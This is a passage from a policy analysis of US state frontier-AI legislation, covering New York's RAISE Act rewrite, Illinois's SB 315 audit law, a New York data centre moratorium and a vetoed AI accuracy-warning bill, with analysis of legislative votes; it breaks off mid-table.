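The most important provision lost in the rewrite was the ban on releasing high-risk models. Under the final law, a large developer must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary when it releases a model. If the assessment finds a high risk, the company can disclose that and still release the model, as long as doing so is consistent with its own safety framework. It may still have good reasons to hold the model back, such as the fear of being sued after a disaster.

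Under the final law, as published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement covers matters such as who owns the company and whom to contact. These requirements apply even if the model is safe, and a company that meets them could lawfully release a dangerous one.

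The maximum fines fell by 90 per cent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2 per cent of revenue to 0.2 per cent, and for later violations from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Gounardes and Bores did get a higher penalty for repeat offenders than California's. But the final law's section on violations no longer lets the attorney general seek an injunction, so she would have to rely on other laws to do so.

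The sponsors' best-known gain was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul had proposed 15 days, starting only once a company was sure that an incident had occurred. Under the final law, the 72 hours start as soon as the company has good reason to believe that one has. This is an improvement on SB 53, but it applies to fewer events than the June text did because the final law uses SB 53's narrower definition of an incident. A company that discovers that a foreign government has stolen its best model doesn't have to tell New York within 72 hours unless somebody has already been hurt.

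Changing the test for who must comply from computing costs to revenue made little difference for the largest companies. MultiState concluded that both versions covered the most advanced developers. The change matters more for a start-up with billions from investors but almost no revenue, and for Chinese companies, which City & State said tend to have lower revenues. The final law is wider in one respect, because it has no cost condition. The June text applied only if a model's training cost more than $100 million, so it would have missed a model that used just as much computing power but cost less to train. Under the final law, every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

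The new office may turn out to be the sponsors' most important gain. It will receive the reports, publish a yearly summary from 2028 and recommend changes to the law. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and MultiState quoted a clause that lets it consider more reporting and publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". A future superintendent could therefore require much more disclosure without new legislation. That power would be a weak basis for restoring the ban on dangerous releases, because it concerns disclosure.

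Smaller edits also favored the sponsors. New York requires a company's safety framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A company may find it harder to satisfy New York's wording with general principles alone, though how much harder will depend on how strictly the new office interprets it.

### Hochul's reasons and her critics

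In a memorandum accompanying her signature, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes this passage and says that the amendments addressed her concern by bringing the law into line with California's.

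She had a point about the drafting. The 3 June version required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and write down "reasonable protections", but they had to work out what those terms meant in practice. Even a company that had tested a model carefully could not be sure a court would find the remaining risk reasonable. The final law is clearer about what a framework must discuss, since it lists ten topics.

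Lawmakers could have made the vague standard clearer by specifying which tests a company should run, or by letting the Department of Financial Services define an unreasonable risk by regulation. The rewrite instead removed the bar, leaving no standard for releases. It made the law more exact about documents, but it let companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

A better argument for the rewrite, and one that fits its content, is that companies benefit from a single set of rules. The biggest developers have had to comply with SB 53 since 1 January 2026, so they can reuse most of that work if New York requires nearly the same documents. New York also gets its own regulator and its own right to sue, and its law would remain in force if California repealed or weakened SB 53. But a second disclosure law that is nearly the same as the first requires little that companies are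 not already doing.

Hochul's record does not suggest that she opposed regulating AI in general. The New York Law Journal (2025) noted that she had signed two other AI bills earlier that month. One requires advertisers to tell consumers when they use AI-generated performers, and the other protects the likenesses of people who have died. But these bills placed narrower duties on companies than the RAISE Act did, and neither could have stopped a leading AI developer from releasing a product.

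Critics saw the rewrite as a victory for the industry. They could point out that AI companies had already helped soften California's SB 53, so copying it let them benefit from that lobbying twice. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us". But he called the result the strongest law in the country and did not accuse Hochul of taking their side. Bores said the deal had shown that SB 53 was only "a first step" and that some in the industry had wanted it to be the ceiling.

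The sponsors had an interest in presenting the compromise as a success, and Hochul had an interest in presenting it as tough regulation. The text of the final law is stronger than SB 53 on deadlines, repeat penalties and oversight, though it has no whistleblower rules of its own. It is much weaker than the bill the legislature passed. City & State called it "watered down", which is fair, but the governor's first offer would have been weaker still.

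### Why lawmakers did not override her

The 58 senators and 119 Assembly members who voted for the bill were enough to override a veto, but Hochul never issued one. The possibility of an override mattered only as a threat during the talks, and a weak one, because the New York legislature had not overridden a governor for nearly two decades.

A hypothetical example shows why the sponsors settled. Suppose they valued the June text at 10, the final compromise at 6 and a veto at 0. If they had rejected the compromise and Hochul had then vetoed the bill, holding out would have been the better choice only if the chance of an override was above 60 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance, holding out would have been worth 0.5, compared with 6 for the compromise. The large June majority would have mattered only if legislative leaders were prepared to call members back for an override vote.

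By the same reasoning, the sponsors should have accepted even the copy of SB 53 if they were certain that Hochul would veto anything stronger. They held out and got more, so they probably doubted that her first offer was final. A veto would have been difficult for her too, because she would have had to explain, in the week of the president's order, why New York should have no frontier AI law when almost every senator wanted one.

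Legislative leaders also needed Hochul to sign their other bills, and a member who wanted to challenge her on AI could not start an override alone.

### The vote to accept the weaker text

Lawmakers still had to pass the chapter amendment, which repealed the new law's main article and replaced it with the agreed text. Gounardes introduced the Senate version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 8 January 2026.

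The Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*. The much stricter text had received the same tally seven months earlier. The Assembly followed on 11 March, BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

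Under the 3 June version, the law would have taken effect 90 days after signature, on 19 March. If the passed version kept that date, the strict law, including its bar on dangerous releases, was in force for about a week before the amendment replaced it. This probably had no practical effect, because companies knew the change was coming. But lawmakers were in a strong legal position by then, because if they had not passed the amendment, New York would have kept the text they voted for in June.

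But breaking an agreement with the governor was as risky for the leaders as ever, and Gounardes himself asked colleagues to accept the weaker text. Any member who had voted for the RAISE Act out of respect for its author had the same reason to vote for the amendment.

However, a single senator could have protested without endangering the deal. The amendment needed 32 votes and got 58, so it would have failed only if 27 supporters had switched. A senator who wanted a reputation for defending strict AI rules could have voted no and blamed the governor for weakening the law. At most one did so, and that senator may have opposed any AI law.

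### Did lawmakers count on a rewrite?

New York legislators had more reason to expect the governor to step in than California legislators had with SB 1047. Hochul often rewrites prominent bills, and this one affected rich companies that were likely to lobby her. A senator who voted yes in June could reasonably have guessed that the bar on release or the large fines would not last. This made a yes vote less risky for members who disliked those provisions.

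But Hochul could also have rewritten or vetoed the other bills of 12 June, and many Republicans still voted against the speed limiters and the sludge ban. A general expectation that the governor would fix bills therefore cannot explain why they treated the AI bill differently. Either they had a reason to think she was especially likely to weaken it, or they objected to it less in the first place. The second explanation is simpler, because so few of the companies were in New York.

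The transcript of that day also shows a senator asking for a veto. James Skoufis, a Democrat, thought that a tax exemption for a religious school might open the way to fraud. He urged his colleagues to vote against the bill and recommended that the governor veto it if it passed. Steve Chan, a Republican, complained that another bill's speed limiters punished the car instead of the driver, but he said he was "up on the bill" (voting for it) and thanked its sponsor for trying. He did not mention the governor. These are only two speeches, but they show that members sometimes vote yes on flawed bills for ordinary reasons, and that some who hope for a veto vote no.

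The size of the RAISE Act's majority is almost no evidence of whether its support was inflated. Of the 21 roll calls that followed it on the calendar, 20 produced majorities large enough to override a veto. That is about 95 per cent, the same rate the earlier example assumed for inflated votes, so an observer who initially saw a 30 per cent chance of inflated support should still see a 30 per cent chance after learning the result. Most of those bills were less important than the RAISE Act, so the comparison is loose, but a somewhat lower rate would hardly change the answer.

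The January vote fits the expected-veto explanation and the rival explanations equally well. Only a large group of dissenters would have helped to tell them apart, and the vote had no such group.

The negotiations are somewhat better evidence, at least about the people who took part. Gounardes, Bores and the legislative leaders let the talks reach a stalemate rather than accept Hochul's first offer, which would have given them a signed AI law to show voters without a serious quarrel with the industry. They won changes that few voters would ever notice, such as a different verb to describe how companies treat risk. They seem to have cared about the policy, not only about taking credit for it. The talks provide no such evidence about the senators and Assembly members who took no part in them.

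## Illinois's SB 315: near-unanimous votes and a willing governor

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Pritzker asked for no rewrite after the votes, so the bill became law as passed. Lawmakers had little reason to expect a veto, which suggests that expected vetoes are not the main cause of lopsided votes on AI bills.

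### Sixteen days from new text to final vote

SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the House on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of hearings and private talks before the votes, including with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a broader bill, a Senate version of one by Representative Daniel Didech, that would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use. She switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. Moore did not report whose red lines they were,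 but Anthropic had supported Didech's stricter plan. Lawmakers dropped some duties before any floor vote, though the Senate passed a separate bill on chatbots and self-harm 57 to 0.

Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May. They postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and specified who could conduct audits and how companies could protect their secrets. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the changes to requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

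At least one of these changes addressed a Republican complaint. On 13 May John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. The final text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

Another amendment made clear that the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue. This was a much smaller concession on liability than OpenAI had supported in April, when it backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 would give developers "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in return for very weak requirements.

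### Who supported the bill and who objected

OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315 by 13 May, eight days before the Senate vote. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, said that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York would create a "de facto nationwide approach" until Congress acted. Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company that already had to follow the California and New York laws would spend little more to comply with a similar one in Illinois, and would prefer it to a different set of rules.

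Smaller companies and trade groups objected to the audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents, who argued that audits were premature without certified auditors or agreed methods. Ninia Linero of TechNet said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition, claimed in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models.

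Didech replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that a group of House members had looked into this before keeping the requirement. The delay until 2028 also gives auditors time to develop methods, though they may not agree on any.

Kudon also said that audits would drain money from start-ups. The bill requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few start-ups will have to pay for them. His point about companies that adapt other developers' models was better. The bill counts the computing power used in both the original training and later changes, so a small company that modifies a very large open model could arguably count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents,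 but it would not need an audit.

### When Pritzker's support became known

On the evening of 27 May, apparently after the House had voted, Pritzker promised to sign the bill. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026) quotes his post on X, which said Illinois was "leading the nation in holding Big Tech accountable". The Senate had voted six days earlier, so neither chamber seems to have had a public promise from him when it voted.

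Pritzker had not campaigned for the bill either. His February address (WGLT, *Read Gov. Pritzker's state of the state and FY 2027 budget address*, 2026) proposed a fee on social media platforms and a two-year pause on new tax credits for data centres, but no rules for frontier models. Senators led the launch on 13 May, and Schweikert's report on it, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions no role for the governor.

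Lawmakers still had good reasons to expect a signature. The emergency management agency, which is part of the governor's administration and would receive the companies' reports, had helped amend the bill before the Senate vote. The agency could have opposed the bill if Pritzker had wanted to stop it. His February address had also attacked the Trump administration at length and accused social media companies of profiting at families' expense. A veto would have aligned him with the White House against state AI laws and blocked a bill that two leading AI companies supported.

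These signs fall short of a promise, but they all pointed the same way. Members may also have had private assurances from his staff.

### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has published a safety framework, followed it, and met the related reporting duties. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. These terms are in the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the House did not amend.

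The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

California and New York also require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in either state's law to Illinois's annual outside audit. Without one, regulators may learn that a developer has not followed its framework only from a whistleblower or after an incident. WTOP reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough, but lawmakers had removed audits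 from the RAISE Act before passing it.

The audit is still a limited check. If a framework promises five safety tests before each release, the auditor can discover that the company ran only three, but does not have to judge whether five would have been enough. If the framework says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has no firm promise to check. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged after the signing that a company could pass its audit and still release something risky. He wanted outside evaluators to judge how risky the models themselves were and whether the models were ready for release.

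### The three state laws compared

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve their main duties for large companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, final RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
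| Safety framework | Publish and follow the company's own | Publish and follow the company's own, in more detail | Publish and follow the company's own, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
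| Power to stop a model | No ban on risky releases | No ban on risky releases, but large developers must file a statement and pay fees to operate | No ban on risky releases |

Illinois took its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its higher penalties for repeat violations from New York. It took the 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, and much of its other wording, from California. The law also protects employees who report dangers and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, prevents local governments from regulating AI. Most of its provisions take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later.

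Whether such a law is too weak depends partly on what lawmakers could write instead. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which may soon be out of date, but it does not justify letting a company release a model after finding that it poses an unreasonable risk of mass deaths. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania supported the bill but worried that such modest standards could become the long-term norm.

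### Why nearly everyone voted yes

The votes are evidence against a strong form of the expected-veto explanation, in which AI bills win huge majorities only because members count on the governor to stop them. Suppose members thought the bill had a 90 per cent chance of becoming law as written. If a member gained 2 by voting yes, as in the earlier example, the vote would be worthwhile only if the member expected a loss of less than about 2.2 from the law itself. In Illinois, either few members disliked the bill that much or the political gain was unusually large.

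Senators' actions after the House vote point to the same conclusion. Seventeen signed on as co-sponsors between 27 and 30 May, when the text was final and Pritzker had promised, or was about to promise, to sign it. Seven were Republicans, including Curran. Before that, Susan Rezin had been the only Republican senator sponsoring the bill. Co-sponsoring a bill that has already passed requires little of a senator and changes nothing, so these senators were taking a public position. But a senator who had voted yes in the hope of a veto would have had good reason not to sign on.

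Members had other reasons to support this bill. Anthropic said in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) that the bill adopted practices leading labs already followed voluntarily. With two of those labs in favour, a member could claim to be regulating powerful companies without a serious fight with them. The same facts made the bill easier for Pritzker to sign, so the wide vote and his willingness to sign may have had a common cause. This makes it hard to tell how much his expected signature affected the vote.

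The other AI bills of that month help distinguish between these explanations. The Senate voted 57 to 0 for limits on ticket-buying bots and 56 to 1 for a rule that businesses must tell callers when they are talking to an automated system. But a bill to stop landlords from using shared software to coordinate rents passed by only 34 to 21, so Illinois Republicans were willing to oppose an AI bill under the same governor. The rent bill placed duties on landlords, and the state's estate agents testified against it. SB 315 placed duties on a few very large companies, and two of the best known had asked senators to pass it. New York Republicans similarly accepted the RAISE Act but opposed rules on drivers and farmland.

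Five senators, all Republicans, voted against SB 315. No one voted against it in the House, although eight of the 118 seats had no recorded vote. Two days earlier, House members had split 66 to 29 over suspending a procedural rule to advance the bill, so their unanimity on the bill itself was not just habit.

None of this shows that California lawmakers were sincere about SB 1047, a much stricter bill. A better test would be a floor vote on a bill banning dangerous releases, if the leading companies opposed it and the governor had already promised to sign it.

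California lawmakers cut the audits from SB 53, and New York lawmakers cut them from the RAISE Act, before either governor had to decide on a bill that contained them. Illinois lawmakers kept them despite the trade groups' objections, passed the bill almost unanimously in both chambers, and got the governor's signature. Newsom and Hochul might have decided differently from Pritzker, who was deciding a year later, with OpenAI's support and with most of the big developers based in another state. Still, the Illinois result makes it more likely that lawmakers in California and New York gave up the audits too early.

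## New York in 2026: a data centre moratorium and a vetoed warning label

New York lawmakers passed two more AI bills in 2026 that technology companies opposed, though neither regulates frontier models as such. One would pause permits for large data centres, which house the computers AI companies use to train and run their models. Governor Hochul responded by ordering a milder pause herself. The other bill would have required AI services to warn users that answers may be wrong. Hochul vetoed it, although it would have cost companies far less.

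### What the data centre bill would do

Both chambers passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S.10642/A.11560) on 4 June 2026, as they finished for the year. The bill bars the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more for one year after it takes effect. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *A. 11560*, still allows companies to renew existing permits and finish centres already under construction. It exempts centres that public research institutions run for research.

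Many of the bill's rules would outlast the pause. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before getting a permit. Electricity, gas and water suppliers would have to charge large data centres separate rates that cover the full cost of serving them, including new infrastructure, so that households do not pay for it. Centres of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90 per cent from 2040. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026) also lists investment in host communities and a requirement to pay construction workers the prevailing wage.

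The department would have 18 months to finish a report on the environmental effects of data centres, but the pause would last only 12. If the act took effect at once, the department could start issuing permits six months before its report was due.

Campaigners had wanted a three-year ban, but lawmakers settled on one year before the governor had to make a decision. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill merged several earlier proposals, narrowing some and expanding others, according to a member who had sponsored three of them (New York State Assembly, 2026).

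### Hochul's own pause

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. The order made New York the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) reported that the order applies to new or expanded centres whose permit applications the state had not declared complete before she signed.

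| | Bill passed on 4 June | Order of 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest centre covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | All new permits and approvals from the Department of Environmental Conservation | The department's discretionary environmental permits |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an impact study, which Hochul expects to take about a year |
| Main exemptions | Renewals, centres under construction, public research centres | Completed applications, and centres mainly for uses such as manufacturing, medical care or education |
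| Hearings, separate rates and renewable energy | Required by law | No equivalent legal requirements |

The order has no fixed end date, so Hochul's pause could last longer than the legislature's if the study is slow. But a governor can shorten or cancel an executive order alone, while repealing a law requires the legislature.

The higher size threshold in Hochul's order excludes only a small share of the demand from large data centres. According to Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, 28 of them were waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts. Even if 27 were just below the threshold, they would account for less than 1,350 megawatts, or about 14 per cent of the total. Some of the projects above the threshold may qualify for an exemption, however. The queue also keeps changing, and Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide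 Data Center* (2026) put the requests at nearly 12,000 megawatts in May.

The bigger difference is in the permanent rules. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, reported that Hochul had asked state officials to consider a fund through which developers would pay for grid improvements. One state agency was drafting a framework for benefit deals between developers and local governments, and another was already working on rules about how data centres should supply their own power. Hochul also promised to seek an end to data centres' sales tax exemptions in 2027. These plans could eventually achieve some of what lawmakers wanted, but most still depended on decisions that officials or lawmakers had yet to make.

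### How Hochul changed her position

In May, as lawmakers began pushing for a moratorium, Hochul said "we're not talking about a full-out moratorium here" and spoke instead of helping communities benefit from data centres. Public radio reporter Jon Campbell recalled the remark in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*. By the time of the vote, she was considering the bill but had not supported a moratorium outright, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers* (2026).

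Six weeks later the governor imposed a moratorium herself. Her office told Hughes that working through the bill with legislative leaders would take time and that she wanted to respond to residents' concerns sooner. It said she might still sign the bill. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) said the order resulted from talks between the governor and the legislature, while WXXI News later said she had acted unilaterally. She may have consulted lawmakers and then chosen the terms alone.

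Hochul then made the pause a key part of her re-election campaign, while polls showed voters were deeply sceptical of data centres. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, had said in June that a moratorium was too broad and that the state should judge each application separately. The order let Hochul take the more popular side without accepting the legislature's permanent rules. Campbell said technology companies were "kind of okay" with her moratorium but "really, really hate" the one lawmakers had passed. He pointed out that the bill covered smaller centres, but its lasting costs seem a likelier reason for the companies' hostility.

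In late November Hochul had still not signed or vetoed the bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide. She could also negotiate a chapter amendment to bring the bill closer to her order.

### Do local costs bring more no votes?

The Senate passed the moratorium by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to the *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* from O'Donnell Solutions, a lobbying firm. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43–17. On either count, opposition was much greater than to the RAISE Act a year earlier. The share of votes cast against rose from under 2 per cent to about 27 per cent in the Senate and from 16 to 28 per cent in the Assembly.

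If RAISE was easy to support because few AI developers are in New York, bills that would visibly hurt members' own districts should get more no votes. The table compares RAISE with other technology bills, using O'Donnell Solutions' totals for 2026.

| Bill | Senate | Assembly | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (2025) | 58–1 | 119–22 | The largest AI developers |
| Origin labels for AI-generated media | 60–1 | 141–0 | AI providers, large platforms, state agencies |
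| Disclosure of AI training data | 53–7 | 137–1 | AI developers |
| Disclosure of AI use in news | 53–7 | 131–1 | News organisations |
| Data centre moratorium | 44–16 | 102–39 | Data centre developers, utilities |
| Yearly reports on AI and hiring | 38–22 | 102–38 | Employers with 50 or more staff, listed companies |
| Ban on prices based on personal data | 39–21 | 100–42 | Retailers |

Most of the table fits the idea. The three bills with the most opposition in both chambers regulate builders, employers or shops, which are kinds of business that members have in their districts. The hiring bill would require only a yearly report, but more senators voted against it than against a freeze on construction. The number of local businesses with a reason to complain may therefore matter more than how much each would have to pay.

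The news bill is an exception, because every region has news organisations, yet only one Assembly member opposed it. A broad coalition of unions and broadcasters supported it, which probably made a yes vote safer. Organised opposition could similarly explain the moratorium vote. News From The States quoted a data centre trade group warning that the freeze would signal that New York was "closed for business", and the state's Business Council criticising the bill's "unworkable mandates".

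A moratorium also appeals to residents worried about power bills and water. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit fighting a data centre project in the town of Lansing, argued that volunteer planning boards should not have to take on billionaires' lawyers alone. A member could therefore vote for the moratorium to protect a district, or against it to protect jobs there. The comparison is also rough because O'Donnell Solutions chose the bills for being interesting, and party loyalty may explain some of the noes. The Senate split almost as sharply, by 39 to 20, over vaccinations for children at summer camp.

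The moratorium vote is a better test of whether lawmakers were relying on a veto than California's vote on SB 1047, because New York's members had clearer signs that a veto might come. Hochul had publicly resisted a full moratorium in May, and Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed a similar bill in April. Even if those signs made a yes vote seem free of consequences, 16 senators and 39 Assembly members voted no. Some Democrats may still have voted yes because they expected Hochul to stop the bill. But lawmakers facing an election in November also had a reason to support it, since voters were worried about utility bills.

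Lawmakers may also reasonably have expected Hochul to negotiate, accepting some restrictions and trying to soften the rest. Heastie said before the vote that they had been talking to her office about the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*.

By O'Donnell Solutions' count, the bill got two more votes in each chamber than an override would require. Cameron's theory predicts a majority of about that size when lawmakers plan to beat a veto. The match could easily be a coincidence, because Democrats alone held about two thirds of the seats, and the hiring bill also got 102 votes in the Assembly. If Hochul vetoed the moratorium, three defections in either chamber would defeat an override.

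### The warning label

The accuracy-warning bill, A.3411, was 30 lines long (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026). It required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its output might be inaccurate. The Assembly passed it on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 3411*). WXXI News described support for the bill as "near-unanimous" (*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

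The bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had a personal reason to want it, because in 2024 Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The Senate passed a version that year, but the Assembly adjourned without voting on it.

Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* reported that Gonzalez's next version originally required a warning that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". That would have raised the question of what counts as inappropriate. The Senate passed this version too, then recalled it from the Assembly and amended it (New York State Senate, 2025). The text that reached Hochul warned only of inaccuracy. It was the first version to pass both chambers, so members had no earlier veto to suggest how she would respond.

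Hochul vetoed the warning label bill on 20 November, more than eight months after the Senate vote. She said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but called the bill's approach "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all". She argued that it would have covered artistic and expressive material that nobody expects to be factual, and that it might have violated federal free speech protections.

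Her objection to the bill's scope is reasonable. A program that writes fantasy stories would have had to give users a true but useless warning that its stories might be inaccurate. The free-speech argument is also stronger for such a program than for one that answers medical questions. American courts are generally more willing to let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products than to let them dictate other speech.

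A short chapter amendment exempting fiction and art could have met much of this criticism. After the rewrite of the RAISE Act, adding a few lines should have been possible, and it is unclear why the two sides did not agree on them in the eight months available.

Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other large technology companies had lobbied against the bill and warned that it might be unconstitutional. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on it. Her reasons for the veto resembled the trade groups' argument, but her own lawyers could have raised the same concern, so the resemblance does not prove that lobbying changed her mind.

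The companies had little to lose from the notice. ChatGPT already displayed one. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type questions. The bill would have made a common practice universal and stopped companies from dropping it later.

Vanel said he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different kinds of platform. He hoped to agree on a compromise with Hochul's office in 2027. "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that," he said. The legislature's two-year session was about to end, so he would have to introduce a new bill and get it through both chambers again.

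### Why Hochul acted on one and stopped the other

Neither the burden on companies nor the size of the majority can explain why the governor vetoed the warning label bill but not the data centre moratorium. A pause on permits can delay a project worth billions of dollars, while the label takes up one line on a screen. The label bill also passed with far less opposition.

Politics is a more likely explanation. Data centres had become an election issue because people connected them with their power bills, and Hochul could campaign on having stopped them. An accuracy notice was unlikely to sway many voters, and she vetoed it 17 days after the election. But she still supported some AI regulation after the campaign. In the days around the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, which suited her emphasis on protecting children.

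Hochul runs the department that issues environmental permits, so she could order a pause on her own terms. But she had no similar way to make private companies display a milder warning, because lawmakers would have had to pass a law requiring it.

Hochul's order paused new data centre projects months before she had to decide on the legislature's bill. It also made that bill easier to veto, because she could tell voters that the state had already stopped new projects. If she vetoed it, New York would keep a temporary pause, which she could end herself, but would not get the bill's permanent rules on rates and renewable energy. Her veto of the warning label bill left no milder rule in its place, though Campbell said Hochul had promised more AI proposals in her State of the State address in January.

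## AI bills that stopped before reaching a governor

Many AI bills die in the legislature, either after a vote in only one chamber or without any floor vote. Both chambers passed SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the warning-label bill that Hochul vetoed. A study of only the bills that reach governors therefore makes legislatures look more eager to regulate AI than they are.

Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose a legislature has ten AI bills, five supported by 80 per cent of members and five by 45 per cent. If leaders bring only the first five to the floor, every recorded vote shows 80 per cent support, although the average across all ten is 62.5 per cent. The same filter can hide a governor's opposition. If he would veto five of the ten and leaders drop three of those to spare him the vetoes, he receives seven bills and vetoes two. His recorded veto rate is 29 per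 cent, although he objected to half of the original bills.

In California, many bills stop in the suspense file. Lawmakers use it to drop politically risky bills as well as expensive ones, without much explanation, according to LAist. In New York, bills often pass one chamber but not the other. The Senate passed 810 bills in roughly the last week of its 2025 session, according to City & State's *Heading home, here's what lawmakers got done in the last legislative week* (2025), but only 563 bills got final approval from both chambers in about the same period. At least 247 of the Senate's bills, or three in ten, therefore went no further that year.

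The New York AI Act, which dealt with transparency and discrimination in AI systems, passed the Senate around the same time as the RAISE Act but died in the Assembly. City & State mentioned intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies but no objection from Hochul. The two chambers differed on more than AI, since the speed limiter bill that many Republican senators had opposed also died in the Assembly.

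The table lists this bill and six others. Most concern discrimination, chatbots or energy, so they are better evidence of how legislatures stop AI bills than of what legislators think about frontier models.

| Bill | Furthest floor vote | Where it stopped | Governor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Senate, 24–12 | House leaders did not call a vote | Threatened a veto |
| Florida SB 482 (2026) | Senate, 35–2 | House speaker did not call a vote | Campaigned for it |
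| Utah HB 286 (2026) | No final vote | House leaders set it aside | Defended states' right to regulate |
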